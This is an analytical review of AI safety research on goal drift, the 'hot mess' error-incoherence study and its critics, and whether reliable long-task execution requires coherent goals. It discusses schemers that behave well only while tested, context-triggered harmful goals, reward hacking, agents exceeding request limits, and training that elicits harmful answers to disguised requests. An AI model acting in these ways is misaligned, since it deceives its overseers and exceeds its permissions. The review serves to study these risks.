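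*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the proposed test. The researchers had three small or mid-sized open-weight models play customers in τ-bench, each with a goal such as changing a flight, and restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's. For most models the difference fell immediately but did not disappear, and in some cases it grew again. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level around which it settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. This resembles the second row of the table, but a model can word its messages differently from GPT-4.1 while pursuing the same goal.

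*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) did roughly the reverse by taking a reminder away. An agent playing a simple game consulted a plan stored outside the model. It never abandoned the plan when it had access to the store, but did so at essentially every step without it. Even then, it did not start aiming at the wrong objects. Arjmandi concludes that losing an intention and attaching it to the wrong object are separate failures. However, the agent without the store could not see the plan it was being judged against, so its departure from that plan is hardly surprising. The result also comes from only a few runs of one game, and the agent never completed a level.

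Nobody appears to have run the full test, including a reminder of the wrong goal, on an agent that has drifted in a task like the trading simulation. The experiment in which Menon and colleagues reversed the goal would be a good place to start. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched as soon as the new goal appeared next to its decision, it had probably overlooked the change at the top of its context. If it did not switch, it would be harder to rule out that the model had taken its goal from its own history.

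## The "hot mess" study: what variation in errors does and does not show

Each of those experiments examined why particular agents failed at a particular task. In the 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein proposed a broader claim, that as AI systems become more capable, their failures will look more like accidents and less like the pursuit of a wrong goal. He supported it with a small survey. In 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the claim on language models. Their results on how errors vary are useful, but their measure cannot distinguish an agent that makes mistakes in carrying out its goal from one whose goal changes.

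### A survey on intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 PhD holders and PhD students who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked the 60 entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The coherence group judged how well "a single fixed utility function" could explain each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". One person who helped compile the list also did one of the rankings, but nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

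The more intelligent entities came out as less coherent among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that highly intelligent AI would probably be a hot mess too, and that its risks would resemble industrial accidents more than a machine taking over the world. This incoherence would also be obvious throughout development, so it would be less likely to surprise anyone.

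The survey is weak evidence about AI. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but ranked coherence very differently, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study and noted that more intelligent creatures might look less coherent only because people understand fewer of their plans.

One reader of the essay raised a further problem with the choice of institutions. Companies that are neither clever nor well organised rarely become well known. On a list of well-known companies, those weak in one quality will therefore tend to be strong in the other, even if the two qualities are unrelated among companies in general.

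### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a standard calculation from statistics. Suppose a tester runs a model many times on the same question and scores each outcome by its squared distance from the right answer. The average of these scores is the error, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{E\big[(y-x)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(y-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E\big[(x-\bar{x})^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

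$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

In this formula, y is the right answer, x is the outcome of one attempt, x̄ is the average outcome, and E means the average over attempts. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right answer, and variance is how widely the outcomes scatter around their average. If a darts player's throws all land in the same spot to the left of the bullseye, the error is all bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If the throws scatter evenly around the bullseye, the error is all variance and the error-incoherence is 1.

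Many tasks are scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single task it equals p, the success rate. Across a set of tasks, it is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the agent tried the same task again. Agent A, which always fails the same tasks, therefore scores 0, and Agent B, which has an even chance at every task, scores 0.5.

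### Three agents and their scores

Suppose a payments agent scores 1 if the money reaches the right supplier and 0 if it goes anywhere else. The table compares three such agents.

| Agent | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants to pay the supplier, but slips on 40% of samples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Never slips, but wants to hide the money on 40% of samples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
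| Wants to hide the money only when the task is tax planning, and the tester uses only tax-planning tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents get the same score, but more reliable execution would help only the first, while the second would hide the money just as often.

The third agent, the switching agent, has goals that change from one context to another. It still gets the score of an agent whose errors are perfectly consistent, because the tester compared attempts within a single context. On ordinary bills it would make no errors, so the ratio would be 0 divided by 0. If the tester pooled the two kinds of task, with tax planning in 40% of the samples, the agent would score 0.6. The score depends on which tasks the tester combines, and none of the three results shows how the agent's goals work.

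### What the study found about long tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which can reason before they answer. The tests included multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science and general knowledge, 500 tasks that required an agent to fix real software, and safety questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question because their estimates stabilized at about that number.

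For the science and knowledge questions, the "hot mess" study used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each. The variance therefore includes some sensitivity to context, but swapping one set of worked examples for another is a much smaller change than giving the model a new role or task. On the software tasks, each automated check of the repaired program counted as an outcome of 0 or 1, so the arithmetic for two outcomes applies directly.

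The clearest finding was that, in every model and on every type of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was because models think longer about harder questions, the researchers split all the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

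This correlation still doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more of them. The variation would then come from the questions rather than the model. This objection matters for explaining the correlation, but the correlation is still enough to predict that failures on long tasks will vary more.

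When the researchers requested more reasoning by raising the models' reasoning budgets, however, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the difference between attempts that happened to be long and those that happened to be short.

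Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged up to 32 of them. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the first agent in the table could average four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. The same calculation applies to the second agent, so averaging can reduce the effect of an occasional harmful goal as well as an occasional slip. But an agent that acts in the world usually gets only one attempt at an action such as paying a bill, so it has nothing to average.

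The safety questions come closest to measuring goals. On one of them, which the researchers picked because the answers varied so much, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every sample. Copies of the same model evidently state different preferences, at least on some questions, but stated preferences have proved a poor guide to what models do. In another version, the researchers removed the answer options and measured how much the free-form answers varied in meaning. This variation mostly grew with the length of the reasoning, but because the questions had no right answer, the researchers could not calculate either bias or the share of error that came from variance.

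### Whether larger models fail more consistently

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. On questions that needed little reasoning, error-incoherence fell as model size increased. On questions that needed the most reasoning, it rose, because variance fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

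The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM objects in a LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of knowledge questions and rose slightly in the fifth. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise.

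Sohl-Dickstein replied in a comment that intelligence and the incoherence of errors clearly rose together in two of three settings, and that only the third was mixed. But those two settings are the 2023 opinion survey and an experiment with tiny purpose-built models. Only the third involved real language models. Both sides could accept the more modest claim that size alone doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

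### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

The experiment with tiny models was the study's most direct attempt to separate goals from execution. It used an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of something, in this case the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Hägele and colleagues recorded about 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained models to predict the next step from the current position. They then placed each model at 4,096 starting points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps. The models ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

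Bias and variance both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this were true of AI in general, it would be reassuring, because a system would learn the right goal before it became effective enough to do much damage with a wrong one.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. RobertM argues that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not a lack of propensity. All the models learned from one optimiser with one target, so none of them had a rival goal to give up. Small models that consistently ended up in the wrong place were bad at finding the lowest point, and larger ones were better. Similarly, if the payments agent always mistypes the same digit of an account number, its error is pure bias, just as it would be if it always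 sent the money to a thief.

Another difference is that the variance in this experiment was between starting points, whereas in the others it was mainly between repeated attempts at the same question. The software always took the model's most probable token, so a model would follow the same path every time from the same starting point.

Sohl-Dickstein found the objection about ability confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can cause one. That fairly describes how the study would need to use the word, but this definition covers two things that writers on AI risk want to keep apart. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list capability and propensity as separate conditions for losing control of AI.

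Sohl-Dickstein also defended drawing conclusions from small models. Researchers have often found that a regular relationship between size and error in toy systems also holds in far larger ones, and Sohl-Dickstein trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. This is a good reason to expect that the trend in bias might continue, but it doesn't show whether the bias reflects skill or goals.

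### From varying errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues use these findings to predict how future AI will fail. Their argument has six steps:

1. The longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance.
2. Making models larger does not reliably reduce that share.
3. People will give more capable models longer and harder tasks.
4. When future AI fails at those tasks, its failures will therefore mostly differ from one attempt to the next.
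5. Failures that differ in this way resemble industrial accidents, while an AI with a misaligned goal would fail consistently.
6. Future AI is therefore less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

As an example of an accident, the "hot mess" study describes an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The first step has the best support. The second is plausible in its modest form. The third is hardly in doubt, given how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete has grown. The fourth is a reasonable extrapolation from 2025 models.

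The argument fails at the fifth step, because an agent's outcomes can vary for reasons other than accidents. The second agent in the table fails on 40% of samples, and each failure is a competent theft. Deliberate variation would also count as variance. A commenter on RobertM's critique pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player with one fixed goal could look highly incoherent to a tester recording its moves.

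An average over many tasks can also hide a consistent goal. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. On 990 of them it has the right goal but makes mistakes 40% of the time, and on the other 10 it always pursues a harmful goal and succeeds. The total variance is 990 × 0.24, or 237.6, and the total error is 990 × 0.4 + 10, or 406, so the error-incoherence is 0.59. Without the harmful goal it would have been 0.60.

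Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion applies only to goals that nobody trained the AI to have. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. More capable models should shrink the first gap, along with variance, but not the second. If developers specify the objective badly, a very capable model's error would be almost entirely bias. They therefore recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. They believe their own tasks had no serious faults of this kind, so their results don't show how common such faults are.

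### The dispute over what the ratio means

RobertM's best-known example shows that error-incoherence doesn't measure total error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, but its error-incoherence is close to 1 because nearly all its error is variance. Calling it incoherent would be misleading, and its high score doesn't rule out that it would pursue a goal against people's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, meanwhile, counts as highly coherent.

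Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but rejected the rest. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. The study is about what the remaining failures will look like, and he considered a ratio the right tool for that. He would also much prefer RobertM's imaginary model to one whose errors were mostly bias, because if RobertM's model did pursue a goal it had not been trained to pursue, that goal would vary across copies and over time.

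The claim about copies follows if the varying outcomes reflect varying goals, but the claim about time doesn't follow even then, because the study never measured whether an agent keeps to one goal within an attempt. It found that longer attempts differ more from one another, which could happen even if each attempt followed a single goal from start to finish.

A member of the research team conceded something close to this in an earlier comment on RobertM's critique. They called "coherence" a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also listed kinds of coherence that the team did not study, including whether errors within a single transcript tend to go together. A tester needs that information to tell a careless agent from the switching agent by their linked choices.

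RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AIs that hide a harmful goal while people are testing them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it consistently brings about an outcome people don't want, which is bias. But a schemer adds this bias to the results only if it acts on its goal during the test. If it behaves well until the test is over, the tester would see only its ordinary mistakes, and might get the same 0.6 as for an honest agent that slips.

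David Johnston offered a more promising defence of the study, and his comments led RobertM to correct parts of the critique. He argued that an AI that was very good at achieving goals in general, but had learned the wrong one, would know the best way to achieve that goal and would usually take it. Its failures would therefore be consistent, like those of the agent that ran past the coin to the place where the coin used to be. Johnston also doubted that a capable AI could draw a new goal at random for each task, since anything that made it lose its goal between tasks would probably do so during them too. On this view, highly varied failures are a sign that an AI is confused rather than competently pursuing a different goal.

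Unlike the ratio alone, the argument gives some reason to attribute varying errors to slips rather than changing goals. It is weaker when applied to an agent like the switching agent, because the label that triggers its harmful goal can stay in the context for the whole episode. Johnston thought it would be well calibrated to call the study extremely weak evidence that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

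Hägele and colleagues also point out that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state according to a rule, and that almost no possible dynamical systems pursue a fixed objective. RobertM replied, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none write grammatical English either, yet language models do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for every useful property. That leaves open whether training produces the right goal before it produces steady pursuit of a goal, which is the only order that would be reassuring.

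### What the researchers changed

After the criticism, the team revised the blog post that accompanied the paper. Sohl-Dickstein then apologised for the original, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and accepted that parts of it were sloppy. The table compares the passages on AI safety in the two versions.

| First version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| The results "are evidence" that failures may look like industrial accidents | The results "are a piece of evidence" for this |
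| Variance dominates on complex tasks | Errors are mostly variance on long tasks, which is the "most robust finding" |
| Larger scale does not imply "supercoherence" | Larger scale does not imply that errors will be more coherent |
| Unpredictable AI is still dangerous | The method needs well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals |

The last change matters most. Researchers can calculate bias only when there is a right answer, so the method works on exam questions and software checks but not on an agent that could be pursuing any of several outcomes. The blog post now includes this limitation next to its claims about safety.

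Hägele and colleagues now use "error-incoherence" where their paper used to say "incoherence", although their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR keeps the older term. The new term is more accurate, but their conclusion goes beyond variation in errors. In the revised paper, they predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably "not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". They also describe the 2023 survey as a study of error-incoherence, though the raters judged how well a single goal explained an entity's behaviour and did not consider repeated attempts at a task.

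RobertM also corrected the critique, which originally said that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. After Johnston objected, RobertM changed this to say that coherence stayed the same or increased in most of them.

### A proposal to split incoherence into three kinds

One reader of the study has suggested that its measure combines three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy. The table sets out the proposal.

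| Kind of failure | What happens | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The agent reads something important early on, but it no longer affects the decision | Repeat the information just before the decision |
| Failure to seek information | One more question or tool call would have revealed the danger, but the agent does not check | Give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information before it acts |
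| Wrong values | The agent takes account of everything relevant and acts harmfully anyway | See whether the failure survives the other two tests |

The reader predicts that lost context accounts for most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured, especially in long attempts. As an attempt gets longer, the agent is more likely to lose track of early information in the growing text, whereas the other two kinds of failure should stay about as common. If so, fixing most of these failures would require better handling of long contexts rather than better values.

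The proposal is conjecture, since it comes with no experiment. It also fits some of the study's tasks poorly. Error-incoherence also rose with length on multiple-choice science questions, even though each question contains all the information the model needs and the model has less to keep track of than an agent halfway through a software project.

The tests would be hard to interpret even on longer tasks. A reminder can give an agent a goal it never had as well as restore one it lost, which the restated-goal test has to allow for. The proposal also has no category for ordinary slips. An agent that had all the relevant information but made an arithmetic mistake would fail the first two tests, and the tester would classify it as having wrong values. Values that were wrong in the same way on every attempt would add to bias, so wrong values could contribute to the measured incoherence only if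 they changed between attempts.

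## Whether reliable execution brings coherent goals or needs them

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether an agent needs a coherent goal to finish long tasks. Language models at the time could not finish long projects and did not seem to have any particular goal. Some researchers thought the two failings were the same shortcoming. Others expected systems to become very good at long tasks without having any goal of their own.

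### The argument from obstacles

The researchers who thought the two rise together used "wanting" in a behavioural sense. An agent wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and in spite of many obstacles. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who attempts a long task in the real world will meet obstacles that nobody could list in advance.
2. An agent therefore cannot prepare a complete plan. Even in chess, a list of replies to every possible sequence of moves would be too long to write down, so the agent has to work out new steps as it goes.
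3. New steps help only if they lead back towards the same outcome. An agent that took up a new aim after every setback would seldom achieve the one it began with.
4. Steering back to the same outcome after all kinds of setbacks is what wanting it means.
5. An agent that reliably finishes long tasks therefore wants something.

They added that the agent might not pursue the goal its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. An agent trained to finish tasks might likewise come to pursue something else that tended to accompany finishing them. If people then tried to switch it off, it would treat them as another obstacle.

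Training can make agents persist for longer. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's command-line work. They cut off each example after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, then had the trained agents attempt each test task eight times. Agents trained on the shortest extracts tended to give up too early. Those trained on 12,000 tokens succeeded in 111 attempts, compared with 78, and 21 of the 33 extra successes involved recovering from an error.

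Extending the examples to 16,000 tokens produced no further successes, but successful runs became longer, which Dang and colleagues interpret as too much persistence. A reliable agent also has to stop at the right time. The experiment supports the third step of the argument within a task, but it did not test whether the agents pursued anything outside their tasks.

### Being good at whatever it is asked

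Critics replied that a system can be good at working out how to achieve X without wanting X. If someone asks it for Y instead, it will work just as well towards Y, because its goal comes from the request. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it does nothing to stop its opponent from tipping over the board.

The difference matters because the best-known warnings about AI concern agents whose goals people cannot change or test. If a new instruction is enough to change what an agent pursues, those warnings do not apply to it in the same way. The critics thought the argument relied on two meanings of "want". In their view, an agent finishing a task wants something in a weak sense, but the argument's conclusions hold only for an agent with a goal of its own.

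Defenders answered that an agent that wants what it is told to want still wants something. They had claimed only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and they treated whether people can control what an agent wants as a separate question. This answer preserves the claim but removes most of its force, because an agent that wants whatever its instructions specify has a misaligned goal only if someone gives it one.

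Another reply was that developers might train an agent to carry out long projects without giving it long-term goals. Suppose a company wants an AI system to carry out a six-month project, and a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The system may learn to do work the reviewer will like without having any goal six months ahead. The company keeps the long-term goal, as a manager does for an employee who thinks only about today's work. It is uncertain whether such a system could compete with one trained on final results, though training on the results of six-month projects would be slow and expensive.

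Defenders can reply that the company and its AI system together still steer towards an outcome. The company also has a reason to let the system handle more obstacles itself, because having a person deal with them takes time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earned high scores more likely. Both sides agreed that heavy use of this method could make an agent's goals harder to see and redirect.

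One critic tried to turn the dispute into a forecast, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred to a random bookshop novel at least half the time. The critic was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The dispute was about this second forecast, but nobody settled how to measure it.

### A million steps without an error

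*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps without an error, although none of its components pursued the overall goal. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

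The researchers made each move a separate job. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Software collected several answers and accepted one once it had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning.

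If each answer is correct with probability p, an answer needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, then:

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad P(\text{no errors}) = P(\text{step correct})^s$$

The formula assumes that errors are independent and, as a worst case, that all wrong answers to a step are the same. The table shows its results for the 20-disc puzzle when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

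| Lead required | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly, though no single model call had to track the puzzle's solved state or resume working toward it after a setback. Reliable execution over a million steps therefore does not require a lasting goal in any component.

But people supplied the strategy, and the puzzle contains no surprises. The argument from obstacles is about tasks where nobody can write such a strategy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, which includes making the plan, and their main experiment studied only execution. They also report promising early results with agents that divide up a problem themselves, but that problem was multiplying large numbers, which has no surprises either.

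They also suggest that dividing work this finely could make it safer, because an agent that sees only one step has little room to cause harm or conspire with others. That is plausible, but voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If the switching agent were given a task labelled "tax planning", every copy would vote to hide the money, so voting would make the theft more reliable.

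### One task or every task

Much of the 2023 dispute is about whether an agent has to keep the same goal across tasks or only within each one. A building contractor might put up a wall for one client on Monday and knock one down for another on Tuesday. To finish either job, the contractor has to stick to that client's goal through bad weather and late deliveries, which is within-episode coherence. But the contractor does not need Monday's goal on Tuesday, and would do Tuesday's job badly if it carried over.

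A defender could fairly say that the contractor has one goal throughout, to do what the client asks, and this predicts what the contractor will do for the next client. But it also makes the danger depend on the clients, and it gives no reason to expect the contractor to work against all of them.

A better objection is that real contractors have goals that outlast each job. They want to be paid and to keep a good reputation, and the money from every job goes into the same account. An AI agent whose episodes are separate may have no equivalent, but three changes could give it something similar.

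An agent with persistent memory, which stores notes and reads them in later episodes, can carry over an aim as well as facts. Menon and colleagues found that some agents continued the goal drift in another agent's record, and an agent might do the same with its own. Memory can also bring an agent's conflicting jobs together, just as a contractor who advises two rival bidders and keeps one notebook will find it hard to serve both faithfully.

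**Projects that run over many episodes.** The goal of a year-long project has to last from one day to the next, but it can be in a planning document that the agent reads each morning. The agent then needs coherence across the episodes of that project rather than across all its work. The document also brings a risk. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, warns that agents can lose safety rules when software compresses their memory. A compression method that keeps what helps with the task may drop a rule that has not yet come up, so the agent could keep its goal but lose the limits on how to pursue it.

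Training that rewards the same outcome in every context might give an AI system a coherent goal. Similarly, a contractor might start working for the inspector's score rather than for the clients if the same inspector scored every job. The critics in 2023 thought that a system that earned high reward in many different contexts was likely to end up with reward, or something that reliably went with it, as its goal. They expected this to become more likely as systems became more generally competent, whatever the length of their tasks.

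Memory and long projects require an agent to keep one goal across more work, but the goal is still tied to that work. Uniform rewards are the more serious exception, because they could give an agent the same unintended goal in otherwise unrelated tasks.

### Whether incoherent agents have reason to change

Even if long tasks do not require goals that hold across contexts, incoherence might be unstable. An agent with inconsistent preferences can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards, which gives it a reason to revise those preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings, so it ends up paying $6 for less than it first got for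 $5.

Grace is answering the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who objects that coherence alone does not predict what an agent will do, because any behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, just as someone who pays to fly to Paris and back may have wanted the trip.

Grace replies that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent as well as on its behaviour. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other are arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the arguing couple have a reason to do something different. Pressure towards coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but it makes some kinds more likely.

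The pressure toward coherence could act in three ways. An agent might revise its own preferences, developers or training might select more coherent agents, or coherent agents might outcompete the others. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original but waste less effort on internal conflict, and so pursue its goals more forcefully.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that humans still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and an agent with habits but nothing like preferences may not be under that pressure at all. Revising preferences can also fail to make them consistent. In the 2022 essay, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them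 equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

Customers may also choose less coherent agents if strongly goal-directed ones cause costly surprises. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Suppose an agent will pay $30 to save an hour of a driver's time when it works on deliveries, but will use up an hour of the same driver's time to save $10 when it works on maintenance. Each pair of decisions costs the company $20 and saves no time. Neither decision is a loss by the agent's own standards, and without memory shared between episodes, the agent can't compare the two decisions. The company sees both results, so the pressure to change the agent comes from the company.

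A company will therefore tend to correct inconsistencies that cost it money. If a harmful goal appears only in rare situations, or if someone else bears the loss, the company has much less reason to correct it. Commercial pressure had evidently not made models' stated preferences coherent by 2026. The largest GPT-5.4 still failed about four in ten ladder tests with reasoning, and changing the writing task could reorder models' rankings.

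### When conflicting goals damage execution

Conflicting goals hinder progress most when they alternately control the same piece of work. Grace's examples are two people with different destinations who take turns driving the same car, and a company with three successive chief executives, each of whom reverses the previous one's policies. If nine in ten steps take the car north and the tenth takes it south, 100 steps move it only 80 steps north. If the steps are evenly divided, it ends up where it started.

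The timing of a goal change matters more than how often the goal changes. The table shows three agents that make no execution errors, on the assumption that any change of goal ruins the task.

| When the agent's goal can change | Chance of completing a 500-step task |
|---|---|
| At every step, with a probability of 1% | 0.7% |
| At the start of an episode, with a probability of 1% | 99% |
| Only when the task is tax planning | 100% on all other tasks |

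To complete 500 steps 90% of the time, an agent could change goals at no more than about one step in 4,700. Training agents to finish long tasks will therefore strongly discourage goal drift within an episode, even if developers never measure it. It will hardly discourage goals that change between episodes, and will not discourage goals that change only in tasks left out of training.

An agent that briefly leaves its task may return before doing lasting damage, but *The Horizon Gap* describes results from Vending-Bench in which agents seldom recovered. In simulated businesses that ran for more than 20 million tokens, capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed. The collapses had no clear connection with the agent's context filling up, so more memory alone may not prevent them.

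A capable agent can have conflicting goals and still execute tasks reliably, as long as the goals stay apart. They stay apart when each task has its own budget and files, nobody runs tasks with conflicting goals together, and the conflict concerns choices that rarely come up. These conditions may fail if a company runs many copies of an agent on shared files. A copy that is cutting costs might cancel a service that another copy needs, and the company would notice its agents interfering with one another. Cross-context incoherence would then be an execution problem as well.

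### What training does to goals in other tasks

Whether training leads a model to pursue the same goal in many contexts is an empirical question. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, but those models had no competing goals, so the results cannot be used to answer this question. Studies that train a model on some tasks and test it on others provide better evidence.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve had one target, and the rest had a second target later in training. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, including shapes and a colour the agents had never seen in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

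They gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. Their predictions were right for 89.7% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores, against 50% for guessing. Training had rewarded the agents only for reaching their targets, but their preferences among new objects were also roughly consistent. Agents trained on a second target often still preferred features of the first.

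This is good evidence that consistent preferences can arise without anyone training for them. But only the objects were new, and the maze was the same kind as before. An agent could rank the objects consistently just by how much they look like its old targets. The result is therefore weaker evidence that an agent would pursue one goal across different kinds of work.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, used more realistic tasks. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to complete computing jobs and could make requests to an outside service. The instructions limited these requests, but the agent could get more work done by exceeding the limit. One version of the training rewarded only the work done. Another also subtracted a penalty if the agent broke a rule at any point. Shen then tested each model on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one had a low limit and the other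 a high one.

| Model | Exceeded the low limit when the rules allowed it | Broke the rules when the low limit applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Rewarded for work only | 100% | 75.0% |
| Rewarded for work, with a penalty | 93.8% | 8.3% |

Training on work alone raised the agent's score for work from 0.83 to 0.999 with the high limit. The training also made the agent behave more similarly with and without permission. Violations therefore increased partly because the limit had less influence, and not only because the agent used the service more often. This is a small-scale example of the danger of rewarding one outcome everywhere.

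The model trained with a penalty did nearly as much work as the other when it had permission, and it rarely broke the limit when it did not. So an agent can become more reliable while its behavior depends more on context, and here that was the safer result. The penalty also helped in unfamiliar tasks where the rules changed partway through. Agents trained with it finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents rewarded only for work.

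Other studies also found that the effects of training can spread, for better or worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded models for good conduct on health questions alone and found less deception and cheating in other subjects. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a toy task also cheated on more realistic programming tasks, though the study leaves open whether cheating spreads beyond code. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training a model to search the web weakened its earlier safety training until the researchers added a penalty for harmful searches.

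Reinforcement learning can also make goals less uniform. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 rounds of training, the model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in maths form, up from 8%. Its answers to plain requests hardly changed, so the training had produced something like the switching agent.

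The researchers also gave some models rules to follow, including rules against causing harm and cheating on tests, before rewarding them for breaking those rules. These models gave harmful answers to maths problems about as often as models without the rules. In a separate experiment, models with the rules learned to cheat on programming tasks, but they cheated only about half as often as a model without the rules on short writing tasks, so the rules still had some effect where the new reward did not apply. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately made their rewards conflict with the rules, so the results show that reinforcement learning can weaken such rules but give little evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

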